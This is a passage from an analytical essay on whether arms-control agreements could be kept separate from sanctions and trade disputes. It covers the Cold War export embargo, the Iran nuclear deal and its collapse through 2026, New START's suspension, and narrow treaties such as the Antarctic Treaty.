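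The nuclear suppliers' group went further, because it made the Soviet Union a partner in controlling exports. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven countries that exported nuclear technology met in London to agree on common rules. Six belonged to CoCom (the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada), and the seventh was the Soviet Union. The group's guidelines, published in 1978, asked importing countries to accept international inspections and called for restraint in selling technology that could produce material for bombs.

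CoCom's atomic energy list covered much the same goods, so these six governments were restricting nuclear exports to the Soviet Union while working with it to restrict nuclear exports to everyone else. The West wanted to deny the Soviet Union technology that could strengthen it, and both sides wanted to stop more countries from building the bomb. Soviet officials could help with the second aim without access to Western reactors, just by applying the agreed conditions to their own sales.

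### Why did they coexist?

Arms control may have proceeded because the embargo was constant. By the time of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, Soviet leaders had lived with it for 13 years, so it gave them nothing new to retaliate against. This explanation fits the period up to 1979 well but the later period badly. The INF talks began, failed, resumed and succeeded under a stricter embargo than that of the 1970s, and the pipeline sanctions were both new and aimed at a project that Moscow valued highly. Familiarity with the embargo probably helped arms control, but was not necessary for it to continue.

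Trade between the superpowers was also small. Even in 1979, a record year, American exports to the Soviet Union were worth about $3.6 billion, or 2 percent of all American exports, and most of that was farm produce. Few people in either country would have lost their jobs in a trade war, so trade disputes were less likely to dominate the relationship. Western Europe had more at stake, which is why the worst quarrel over the pipeline sanctions was within NATO. But the low volume of trade cannot explain Soviet restraint in 1982, because the gas exports Reagan was trying to obstruct mattered a great deal to Moscow.

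A more important reason arms control could proceed under the embargo is that the Soviet Union did not need the embargoed goods to comply with the treaties. It designed and built its own missiles, and the treaties limited how many it could have. It did not need Western computers to stay within a limit or dismantle a launcher, so the export ban could grow stricter without preventing compliance. Trade and weapons were not completely separate. In 1972 the United States licensed the sale of American grinding machines for making tiny ball bearings, and critics later argued that these had made Soviet missiles more accurate. But SALT limited the number of missile launchers, not the accuracy of the missiles. The limit may even have given the United States another reason to keep the embargo, because missile quality mattered more once the Soviets could not build as many as they liked. Advanced chips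 are tied much more closely to what an AI agreement might have to limit than the embargoed goods were to the limits in the missile treaties.

Both governments also feared nuclear war more than they resented each other's trade policy, which gave them a reason to negotiate that no trade dispute could remove. This explanation is convincing for 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and it fits Reagan, who, as Kieninger stresses, hoped to abolish nuclear weapons. But fear did not always keep the two governments negotiating. In the autumn of 1983, when public fear of nuclear war was as high as it had been in years, Soviet leaders walked out of the talks because the new American missiles alarmed them so much.

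## Could Iran's nuclear sanctions be separated from the others?

In the Cold War missile treaties, each side limited its weapons in return for limits on the other's, so the CoCom embargo could stay outside them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran exchanged limits on a nuclear programme for relief from sanctions, which made trade half of the bargain. The negotiators could still separate some sanctions from others, and the United States lifted those it called nuclear-related while keeping those it based on terrorism, missiles and human rights. This helped make an agreement possible, and it worked for about two years. But the categories were weak, because a government can impose the same penalty on the same bank for a different stated reason.

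### How the deal sorted the sanctions

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union (USIP, *2015 Final Nuclear Deal*, 2015). Iran promised that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the level needed for a bomb, and keep less than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would check that Iran kept to these limits.

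On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps, and the United States lifted sanctions the same day. OFAC, the Treasury office that runs American sanctions, explained the new rules in its *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016).

| Who was dealing with Iran | What they could now do | What remained off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign companies and banks | Deal in Iranian oil, banking, insurance, shipping, metals and cars | Significant dealings with the Revolutionary Guards or others on the US blacklist |
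| Foreign subsidiaries of US companies | Certain business, under a general licence | Business outside the licence |
| Americans, including US banks | Sell passenger aircraft with case-by-case approval; import carpets and food | Almost everything else |

Foreign companies gained most because the United States mainly lifted secondary sanctions and kept its primary embargo, the ban on Americans' own trade with Iran. It took more than 400 names off its blacklists but left more than 200 Iranian or Iran-related ones. Europe went further and ended all its nuclear-related economic and financial sanctions, according to Steptoe's *JCPOA Implementation Day Ushers in Extensive, but Still Risk-Fraught, Iran Sanctions Relief*.

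Annex II of the deal defines the American nuclear-related sanctions by listing them, and the United States declared the list complete. Which sanctions counted as nuclear-related was partly a matter of negotiation. For example, the list included sanctions on dealings with Iran's central bank, which could also have been classed as terrorism sanctions. When Congress passed a law against such dealings in 2011, it cited both Iran's support for terrorism and its pursuit of nuclear weapons.

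The American relief was also easy to reverse. President Barack Obama waived some laws, promised not to use certain powers and revoked several executive orders. The deal did not require the United States to seek repeal of the laws in Congress until eight years after it took effect, unless the IAEA concluded sooner that all Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

### What the United States promised not to do

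In paragraph 26, the US administration promised not to reimpose the sanctions listed in Annex II or impose new nuclear-related ones. The promise was "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress", which left room for Congress to act on its own. Iran stated that it would treat either step as grounds to stop carrying out some or all of its commitments.

Sanctions are difficult to separate when the same penalty can be reimposed for a different reason. If the United States removed a bank from its blacklist as a nuclear matter and later put it back for financing terrorism, Iran could argue that this reimposed a sanction listed in the deal. The United States could argue that it was using a power the deal did not restrict. Paragraph 26 does not settle the dispute. Paragraph 28 comes closer, because it rules out "exceptional or discriminatory regulatory and procedural requirements"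 in place of the lifted sanctions, but a terrorism listing is not obviously a procedural requirement.

In paragraph 29, the United States and Europe agreed to refrain from any policy "specifically intended to directly and adversely affect" the normalization of trade with Iran, if the policy was inconsistent with their promise not to undermine the deal. To show a breach, Iran would therefore have had to prove what a government intended, and a government that could plausibly cite terrorism could always say it had another aim.

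#### The snapback

Paragraphs 36 and 37 provided for a snapback, a procedure that restores lifted sanctions if a party is found in breach. A party with a complaint first took it to a commission of all the parties, then to foreign ministers or an advisory board, or both. This took about 35 days unless the parties agreed to extend it. If the complaint remained unresolved, the party could notify the UN Security Council, which then had 30 days to adopt a resolution *continuing* the relief. If the Council did not adopt one, the old UN sanctions came back.

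Russia and China, which can usually veto sanctions, therefore could not block their return, but the United States, Britain or France could veto an attempt to prevent it.

The procedure covered only commitments under the deal, so an Iranian missile test was not grounds for using it. The Security Council resolution endorsing the deal called on Iran to refrain from some missile activity, but the negotiators had added a footnote stating that the resolution's provisions were not part of the deal. But the old UN resolutions that would return also restricted Iran's missile work and arms trade, so a nuclear breach could bring back penalties on both.

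### A European bank in 2016

Suppose an Italian bank wanted to lend an Iranian petrochemical company €20 million to buy Italian compressors. European law now allowed the loan, and the United States had promised not to punish foreigners for this kind of business.

If the contract was in dollars, however, the payment would normally pass through a bank in New York. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew said the embargo still applied to American banks, according to the law firm Orrick (2016). The Italian bank could not get around this by hiding the Iranian connection, because foreigners were still forbidden to cause the export of American services to Iran, so it would have to lend in euros.

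It would then have to check the buyer, the buyer's owners, the Iranian bank and the shipping company against the blacklist. The Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces with large business interests, often worked through companies that did not carry their name. OFAC treated a company as acting "knowingly" if it should have known the facts, even if it did not.

The negotiators had foreseen part of this. Under a footnote, a foreign bank would not be punished just for dealing with an Iranian bank that also served blacklisted customers, as long as the foreign bank took no part in those customers' transactions. But the foreign bank still had to be sure about its own customer.

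Suppose the bank expected to earn €200,000 on the loan and saw a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that would cost it €1 billion in fines and lost American business. The expected loss would be €1 million, five times the profit, so a bank could reasonably refuse the loan even though every government involved had said it was legal. The fear was realistic, since the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

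In May 2016, US Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to reassure them. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, who had previously run sanctions policy at the US Treasury, replied in a newspaper article that HSBC had no intention of doing new business involving Iran.

### How much relief did Iran get?

Iran received substantial relief in trade where buyers needed little from large banks. Its crude oil exports roughly doubled, from a little over 1 million barrels a day before the relief to more than 2 million. Trade between Iran and the European Union rose from under €8 billion in 2015 to about €21 billion in 2017, and much of the increase came from oil. Iran's economy grew by more than 12 percent in the year from March 2016, but the non-oil economy grew by only about 3 percent.

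Large investments came much more slowly. Iran Air ordered 180 aircraft from Airbus and Boeing but had received only three when the United States revoked the licences in 2018. An encyclopedia article, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, attributes the limited economic effect to the sanctions the United States kept. Iran's weak banks and poor business climate also deterred investors, so better drafting would not have solved the whole problem.

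The separation worked at first. On 17 January 2016, the day after lifting the nuclear sanctions, the Treasury blacklisted 11 people and companies for helping Iran's missile programme. Iran protested but stayed within the nuclear limits. This is good evidence of compartmentalization, though the new sanctions were small compared with the relief Iran had just received.

### How the categories failed

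On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. He complained that the nuclear limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the Middle East. Two weeks later his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, set out 12 demands for a new agreement that would link the nuclear limits to issues the deal had kept separate. They included an end to Iranian support for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, and the withdrawal of Iranian forces from Syria.

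The United States reimposed the sanctions it had lifted by November 2018, and most European companies left Iran. Britain, France and Germany set up a payment company, INSTEX, to trade with Iran without using dollars or American banks. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before it closed in 2023. Iran stayed within the main nuclear limits for more than a year after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal, then began to exceed them in July 2019.

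#### The central bank

In September 2019, days after an attack on Saudi oil facilities that Washington blamed on Iran, the US Treasury used its counterterrorism powers to blacklist Iran's central bank. It accused the bank of sending billions of dollars to the Revolutionary Guards' foreign operations branch and to Hezbollah.

The bank was already under sanctions, so the immediate economic effect was limited. But a later president who wanted to restore the JCPOA would now have to lift a terrorism sanction to provide relief that the deal had classed as nuclear. Some supporters of the policy openly hoped this would make it harder to return to the deal. The terrorism accusation may still have been true. A rule against relabelling is hard to enforce because a listing can rest on real evidence and also relabel an old sanction.

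The change also disrupted trade in food and medicine, which the United States said it wanted to protect. The exceptions for these goods did not cover dealings with a central bank blacklisted for terrorism, so the Treasury had to issue a new licence for those dealings in February 2020.

#### The Revolutionary Guards

President Joe Biden tried to revive the deal in talks that began in Vienna in April 2021. By March 2022 the negotiators had a nearly complete text, but Iran also wanted the United States to remove the Revolutionary Guards from its list of foreign terrorist organizations, where Trump had put them in April 2019.

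Iran could argue that the listing of the Guards was part of the pressure campaign that followed the American withdrawal, so a return to the deal should reverse it. American officials answered that the listing was unrelated to the nuclear programme and that Iran would have to offer something outside the nuclear deal to have it removed. Biden refused to remove it. The Guards would have remained under other American sanctions even without the listing, so the dispute was more about a political label than about money.

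That August, Iran reportedly dropped the demand. The talks then stalled over other matters, including an IAEA investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites and Iran's wish for guarantees against another American withdrawal. The listing delayed the talks at a critical time but was not the only reason they failed.

### The European snapback of 2025

Britain, France and Germany started the snapback on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June, and Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The three governments offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

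They had other disputes with Iran, notably over the drones it had supplied to Russia for the war in Ukraine, but both their complaint and their offer concerned the nuclear programme. On 19 September a Security Council resolution to continue the sanctions relief received only four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. The UN sanctions returned on the night of 27–28 September, three weeks before the option to restore them would have expired.

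The procedure worked as designed, but it did not bring Iran back into compliance. Iran, Russia and China denied that the sanctions were legally in force, and the UN could do little to enforce them without Russian and Chinese cooperation. By then the threat was also weaker than in 2015, because the United States had already taken away most of the relief that Iran stood to lose.

### One package in 2026

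The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. After a ceasefire in April, Trump and Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on 17 June that dropped the earlier distinction between nuclear and other sanctions. According to Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), the United States would end "all types of sanctions", primary and secondary, on a schedule to be set in a final deal. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision.

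The memorandum also covered the war in Lebanon, the American naval blockade, frozen Iranian funds and a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion. It did not mention missiles. Talks on a final deal could begin only after the two sides had started to carry out the ceasefire, reopen the strait, lift the blockade, allow oil sales and release funds. These steps had to continue, so a breakdown over shipping could stop the nuclear talks.

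The first sanctions relief already served several purposes. On 22 June the Treasury suspended oil sanctions until 21 August, and Bessent cited both free passage through Hormuz and the return of nuclear inspectors, according to Gulf News' *US temporarily suspends Iran oil sanctions, says nuclear inspectors to return*. Vice President JD Vance added that Iran would spend any unfrozen money on American goods such as soybeans. Iran's foreign ministry said the two sides had not discussed nuclear details. The sanctions expert Fishman, in *Iran Won the Strait of Hormuz. But Can It Keep It?*, sees the memorandum mainly as a deal to reopen the strait.

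Fighting resumed about two weeks after the announcement. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Doha at the end of June, but by mid-July the memorandum had collapsed, according to the Associated Press's *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026). The collapse can't fairly be blamed on the broad package alone, since the two countries had just been at war and a narrow nuclear agreement might not have survived renewed bombing either.

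Some linkage continued in the later talks. In late September an American official said Trump would bend on sanctions if there was progress on nuclear issues, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump willing to bend on Iran sanctions*. By 21 November the talks had stalled over the uranium stockpile. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* quotes Iranian Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi asking what the point of an agreement would be "if it is violated two months later and war resumes".

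The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that at the start of December, Qatar and Pakistan were still trying to restart negotiations while the American blockade of Iranian ports continued. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed letting Iran enrich a limited amount of uranium in return for free navigation through Hormuz, which would link the two disputes directly. Trump said he was no longer seeking a deal, according to BOL News' *UN chief says US attack on Iran was a miscalculation*.

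### Was the 2015 deal too narrow?

Defenders of the JCPOA argue that it was possible only because it was narrow. Russia and China agreed with the West that Iran should not have a nuclear bomb, but Russia was fighting on Iran's side in Syria within months of the deal. Iran regarded its missiles as essential to its defence and refused to negotiate about them. If the talks had also covered missiles and regional conflicts, there might have been no deal that everyone preferred to failure. Defenders also argue that Iran's missiles and allied militias would be more dangerous if Iran had nuclear weapons, so it made sense to deal with the bomb first. Their best evidence is that Iran implemented the nuclear limits and the IAEA could verify them.

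Critics reply that no American government could keep easing sanctions in return for nuclear restraint while Iran armed groups that attacked American allies. Money is interchangeable, so oil income that Iran earned through sanctions relief could pay for missiles or militias. Israel and Saudi Arabia, the countries most exposed to both, opposed the deal. Sanctions over missiles and militias also reduced the economic benefits Iranians had been promised, which weakened support for the deal in Iran.

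The critics are right about the political weakness, but the withdrawal does not clearly support their explanation. Trump also objected to the nuclear terms, especially their expiry dates, and almost all Republicans in Congress had opposed the deal from the start. The other parties, several of which also objected to Iran's missiles, stayed in the deal, and a different US president might have done the same.

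The critics also need to show that Iran would have accepted a wider deal. Pompeo partly tested this in 2018 when he offered to end the main American sanctions if Iran met his demands. Iran did not accept, even after the United States reimposed the lifted sanctions later that year. It might have accepted a smaller package, perhaps a limit on missile range in exchange for access to dollar payments, which would have given both sides something the JCPOA left out. The 2015 negotiators did not test that exchange, and after 2018 Iran had much less reason to believe an American promise of relief.

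## Why did New START withstand the sanctions of 2014 and fail after 2022?

Unlike the Iran deal, New START promised neither side any economic benefit, so the United States could impose sanctions on Russia without breaking it. The treaty, the last to limit American and Russian nuclear forces, worked normally through the sanctions that followed Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. It broke down after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The war and American support for Ukraine explain the breakdown better than sanctions do, although Russia said that sanctions were preventing its inspectors from traveling to the United States. The two countries stopped inspections and data exchanges, but both still seem to have stayed at or near the treaty's limits.

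### What the treaty required

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. Each country had seven years to bring its long-range forces within three limits:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not

A satellite can find a missile silo but can't show how many warheads are on the missile inside, as Brookings' *New START Turns Four* (2015) explains. Each country could therefore make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, they received a list of the number of warheads on every deployed missile there, then chose one missile and checked it against the list. The hosts did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose, so a false list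 was risky.

The two countries also exchanged full data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. Officials were supposed to meet at least twice a year in the Bilateral Consultative Commission to settle technical problems.

New START relied on inspectors who needed visas and aircraft, so sanctions could interfere with it more easily than with SALT II, under which each side checked the other's compliance mainly from a distance.

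### Implementation after Crimea

The United States and its allies imposed sanctions on Russian officials in March 2014 and on major banks and energy companies that summer. Russia banned most Western food imports in August. Some officials in both countries wanted to link New START to the growing economic conflict.

On 8 March unnamed Russian Defence Ministry officials threatened to stop receiving inspectors. They claimed that Western threats over Ukraine counted as *force majeure*, an event beyond a party's control. Four days later, Deputy Defence Minister Anatoly Antonov ruled out stopping inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Checks Unaffected by Ukraine Crisis*. The US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped spending on the treaty's reductions until Russia met conditions that included respecting Ukraine's sovereignty. The Senate opposed this,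 and the final law required only a report on why the treaty was in America's interest (Reif 2015, *Top Russian Official Backs New START*).

Both governments therefore had a proposal to link the treaty to Ukraine and rejected it. This is good evidence that they compartmentalized on purpose.

Inspections and notifications continued too. Each country made all 18 of its allowed inspections in the year from February 2014, as it had in the three previous years. By February 2023 the two had made 328 inspections, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). The full allowance for the nine years before the pandemic was 324, so they probably used nearly every inspection available. They exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year in the treaty's first four years (7,877 in total) and about 2,200 a year over the next eight.

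Their forces also came down to the limits:

| Date of count | US deployed missiles and bombers | US warheads | Russian deployed missiles and bombers | Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 882 | 1,800 | 521 | 1,537 |
| September 2014 | 794 | 1,642 | 528 | 1,643 |
| March 2015 | 785 | 1,597 | 515 | 1,582 |
| February 2018 | 652 | 1,350 | 527 | 1,444 |
| Last declared (Russia September 2022, US March 2023) | 662 | 1,419 | 540 | 1,549 |

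The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) reports that both countries met the limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the longest extension it allowed, while the Crimea sanctions were still in force.

The table suggests one reason for Russia's restraint in 2014. The United States still had to remove 94 deployed missiles and bombers to meet the treaty's limit, while Russia was already far below it. By ending the treaty, Russia would have released the United States from the larger cut. The 2014 sanctions also didn't stop ordinary flights between the two countries, so they didn't keep inspectors from traveling.

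### What broke instead

Other nuclear cooperation did not survive the Crimea crisis. Since the 1990s the United States had paid for fences, alarms and other protection at Russian nuclear sites. In spring 2014 the US Energy Department restricted its contacts with Russian nuclear institutes. In December Russia told American officials that it would no longer accept help securing nuclear material at most of its sites. It also stayed away from the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit in Washington.

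Theft of Russian nuclear material would have endangered both countries, but Russia had less to lose from ending this programme than from ending New START. By then it could pay for its own guards and alarms, and the programme sent American specialists into Russian sites without giving Russians similar access in the United States.

The plutonium agreement lasted a little longer. In 2000 the two countries had each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, enough in total for about 17,000 warheads. Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016. His conditions for resuming it included the repeal of the Magnitsky Act and the sanctions over Ukraine, compensation for the damage they had caused, and a cut in American forces in countries that had joined NATO since 2000.

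This was tactical linkage, since a visa ban on Russian officials has no bearing on how to destroy plutonium. But the two governments also disagreed about the plutonium itself. Both had planned to turn it into reactor fuel. The American fuel plant was years late and far over budget, so the Obama administration wanted to dilute the material and bury it instead. Putin objected that the United States could later dig it up. His conditions were so broad that he can hardly have expected Washington to accept them. It did not, and in October 2025 he signed a law withdrawing Russia from the agreement.

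### From the pandemic pause to the suspension

The first interruption of New START came in March 2020, when the two governments agreed to stop inspections because of COVID-19, not sanctions. They continued to exchange data and notifications, which did not require travel.

Inspections were still paused because of the pandemic when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The United States and its allies responded with much heavier sanctions than in 2014 and closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. In June the United States declined to renew the pause, and in early August it notified Russia that it intended to inspect a site.

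On 8 August Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection. It relied on a clause, quoted in DFNC's *Temporary Measures*, that allows temporary exemptions "in exceptional cases". The United States replied that the clause covered problems at particular sites and could not be used to exempt every base at once.

Russia's Foreign Ministry complained mainly that American allies had closed their airspace to the planes that carried Russian inspectors, while American inspectors could still reach Russia. The ministry also cited rising COVID-19 infections in the United States and called the suspension temporary, according to Meduza's *Russia suspends inspections stipulated in New START arms control treaty* (2022). JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022) reports that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov called the American notice the "trigger" and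 said it looked like "an outright provocation".

The treaty's commission had last met in October 2021, according to AP's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* (2023). It was due to meet in Cairo in late November 2022, with inspections on the agenda. Russia called off the meeting days beforehand, blaming Washington for the terrible state of relations, and refused to set a new date.

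In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to reschedule the commission's meeting. On 21 February Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. He said Russia would resume participation only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks (Bugos 2023, *Russia Suspends New START*). Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits until the treaty expired.

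### Was it the sanctions or the war?

The closed airspace was a real obstacle, at least in principle. A Russian inspection plane had to cross or avoid countries that no longer admitted Russian aircraft, and those countries had not closed their airspace in order to stop inspections. If the closures had been Russia's true reason for refusing inspections, the case would be a clear example of unplanned spillover.

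In August 2022 a U.S. spokesman denied that sanctions prevented Russian inspections. The following March, the U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) stated that Russian inspectors had visas and workable air routes and could also take commercial flights. That was seven months after Russia refused inspections, so it does not prove that every route was open in August. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Russia’s Suspension of Nuclear Weapons Inspections Is Latest Blow to Arms Control* calls Russia's explanation "disingenuous" and points out that governments could have made exceptions for treaty flights.

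Russia's own conduct is stronger evidence. It had not notified the United States of a planned inspection since February 2020, so it never formally tested whether its inspectors could get in. It also cancelled the meeting at which the two sides could have arranged visas and routes. Putin's condition for returning to the treaty was an end to American support for Ukraine, which no arrangement for inspectors could have provided.

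Other parts of the treaty also continued for a full year under the sanctions. Russia declared its forces in March and September 2022, and it kept sending notifications until 28 February 2023. Sending this data did not require an air route, so Russia stopped by choice.

Russia gave several other reasons:

- **American support for Ukraine.** Russia said the United States wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on it, and that it could not separate arms control from this. The scale of American arms deliveries was the largest change since 2014, when Obama had refused to send weapons.
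- **Attacks on bomber bases.** Ukrainian drones struck Engels, a base for Russia's nuclear bombers, in December 2022. Russia alleged American help and argued that inspections could assist further attacks, a claim that NTI's *Risky Business* describes. The worry was not absurd, since the United States shared intelligence with Ukraine. But the strikes came after Russia had refused inspections and cancelled the Cairo meeting, so they can explain only the suspension.
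- **Converted American weapons.** Russia said it could not confirm that 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers were no longer able to use nuclear weapons. This was a genuine treaty dispute, but it was years old, and Russia had extended the treaty in 2021 despite it.

Analysts read the suspension in two ways. In *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, Bugos (2023) quotes Heather Williams, who thought Russia had probably tried to use the treaty as leverage to make Washington abandon Ukraine. That would be tactical linkage, and it failed. Andrey Baklitskiy wrote that the treaty "is suspended because relations are bad", which suggests Moscow may not have expected to gain anything. Putin's demand supports Williams's reading, but Russia could have had both motives.

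The treaty was also worth less to Russia by then. The United States had finished its reductions in 2018, so besides the limits, the treaty mostly provided information. Brookings had argued in 2015 that this information was always more valuable to Washington, because Russia was the more closed society. The pandemic made it easier still for Russia to refuse inspections, since it only had to keep inspectors from returning rather than expel them. By suspending verification and keeping the limits, Russia could hurt the United States without inviting an American build-up.

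The breakdown is weak evidence that sanctions destroy arms control, because war and sanctions escalated together in 2022 and most of what Russia said and did suggests the war was the cause. The years from 2014 to 2021 are a better test of the effect of economic conflict, and the treaty survived them.

### The limits without the inspectors

The United States responded by withholding its own cooperation under the treaty. It withheld its twice-yearly data in March 2023. On 1 June it also stopped sending notifications about its weapons, declined to share data from missile flight tests, and revoked Russian inspectors' visas and the clearances for their aircraft, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). Washington had now deliberately created the obstacle to inspections that Russia had complained of the previous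 summer, but promised to remove it if Russia complied again.

Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but it became harder to tell whether Russia did. In its last declaration, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states with high confidence that Russia did not go far above the limits in 2024. It also says that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, and that officials could not certify that Russia had complied.

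As with SALT II after Afghanistan, each side could detect a large build-up and match it. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated that both countries' deployed strategic forces would roughly double if they loaded their missiles and bombers with as many warheads as they could carry. That prospect made the limits partly self-enforcing, but not the inspections, because Russia could hide its own warheads and still benefit from American restraint.

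### Talks about what came next

The two governments shielded the existing treaty from their quarrels better than they shielded new talks. After Russia annexed Crimea, they met only occasionally on strategic stability, which means reducing each side's incentives to strike first or to build more weapons. They held a round in Helsinki in 2017, but Russia cancelled the next one in March 2018 after the United States pulled out of a meeting on cybersecurity. Biden and Putin started a more regular dialogue in June 2021, and officials last met in January 2022.

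Washington itself suspended that dialogue after the invasion. In September 2022 it also required inspections under New START to resume before talks on a successor could begin, the Arms Control Association reports. This requirement was substantive linkage, because a new treaty would probably have needed inspections too. Suspending the dialogue was harder to defend on those grounds. Talks on nuclear risk arguably mattered more once Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons, although meeting as usual could have suggested that the invasion would have few consequences for Moscow.

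The two governments then switched positions, with the United States seeking to keep arms control separate from other disputes and Russia refusing. On the day Putin suspended the treaty, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the United States was ready to discuss strategic arms "irrespective of anything else going on in the world". In June 2023 National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan offered talks without preconditions. Russia rejected the offer, and in January 2024 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that arms control could not be separated from Western support for Ukraine.

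### Expiry and the Shenzhen summit

The treaty allowed only one extension, so it had to end on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections or data exchanges. Trump said it sounded "like a good idea" but never formally accepted it. When the treaty expired, he called for a new and better one. Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, but neither country had a legal duty to do so or an agreed way to check the other's compliance.

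Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that these were the first talks on the subject between leaders since the treaty expired. The session lasted about an hour and a half, including interpretation. The three reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue and made no commitment to limit weapons. Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three countries.

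The disagreement in Shenzhen was about the weapons. Trump wants China in any new agreement, but China has a little over 600 warheads by outside estimates, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Beijing says the other two must make large cuts before it will accept limits of its own. Economic conflict was not the obvious obstacle, since Trump had rejected new sanctions on Russia, and he and Xi had extended their trade truce that month.

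## Which narrow treaties outlasted conflict between their parties, and why?

Some agreements with narrower subjects than New START's have survived worse conflicts between their parties, including the Antarctic Treaty (1959), the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) and the joint management of Barents Sea cod by Norway and Russia (since 1976). The Indus Waters Treaty (1960) survived three wars between India and Pakistan, but India stopped carrying it out in April 2025. The main difference seems to be what each party would lose by leaving. Russia would lose access to the best cod, whereas India gave up no water because it lies upstream of Pakistan.

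### Antarctica during the Falklands War

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. In 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests south of latitude 60°S.

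Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty sets territorial claims aside without settling them. By signing, a country neither gives up its own claim nor recognizes anyone else's. Nothing it does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new one. If Argentina runs a research station for 40 years on land that Britain also claims, the station adds nothing to Argentina's legal case, so Britain has no need to expel the staff or build a rival station.

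Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets the treaty's main members send observers into any station at any time, without the host's permission. American observers visited Soviet stations in 1964. Moscow probably found inspection easier to accept in Antarctica than at home because it had few military secrets there.

In April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. Britain also froze Argentine assets and banned Argentine imports. The fighting stayed north of the Antarctic Treaty area. After the Argentine surrender in June, British forces removed an Argentine party from Southern Thule, an island at about 59 degrees south. They left alone the Argentine station in the South Orkneys, which Britain also claims but which lie just inside the treaty area. Also in June, British and Argentine diplomats took part in talks in Wellington on Antarctic minerals.

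Both governments therefore kept the treaty separate from their war over neighbouring territory. This was a fairly easy test, because neither had much to gain by fighting in Antarctica in midwinter. Leaving the treaty would also have been slow. For its first 30 years, it allowed withdrawal only after a failed amendment, and even then a country had to wait two years after giving notice.

### Rules for rival navies

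In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships routinely followed each other at close range. An American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967, and a Soviet bomber crashed near an American aircraft carrier a year later. The two navies negotiated rules that their governments signed at the Moscow summit in May 1972. Ships had to keep clear of each other's formations and signal their intentions. Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy or where it could sail.

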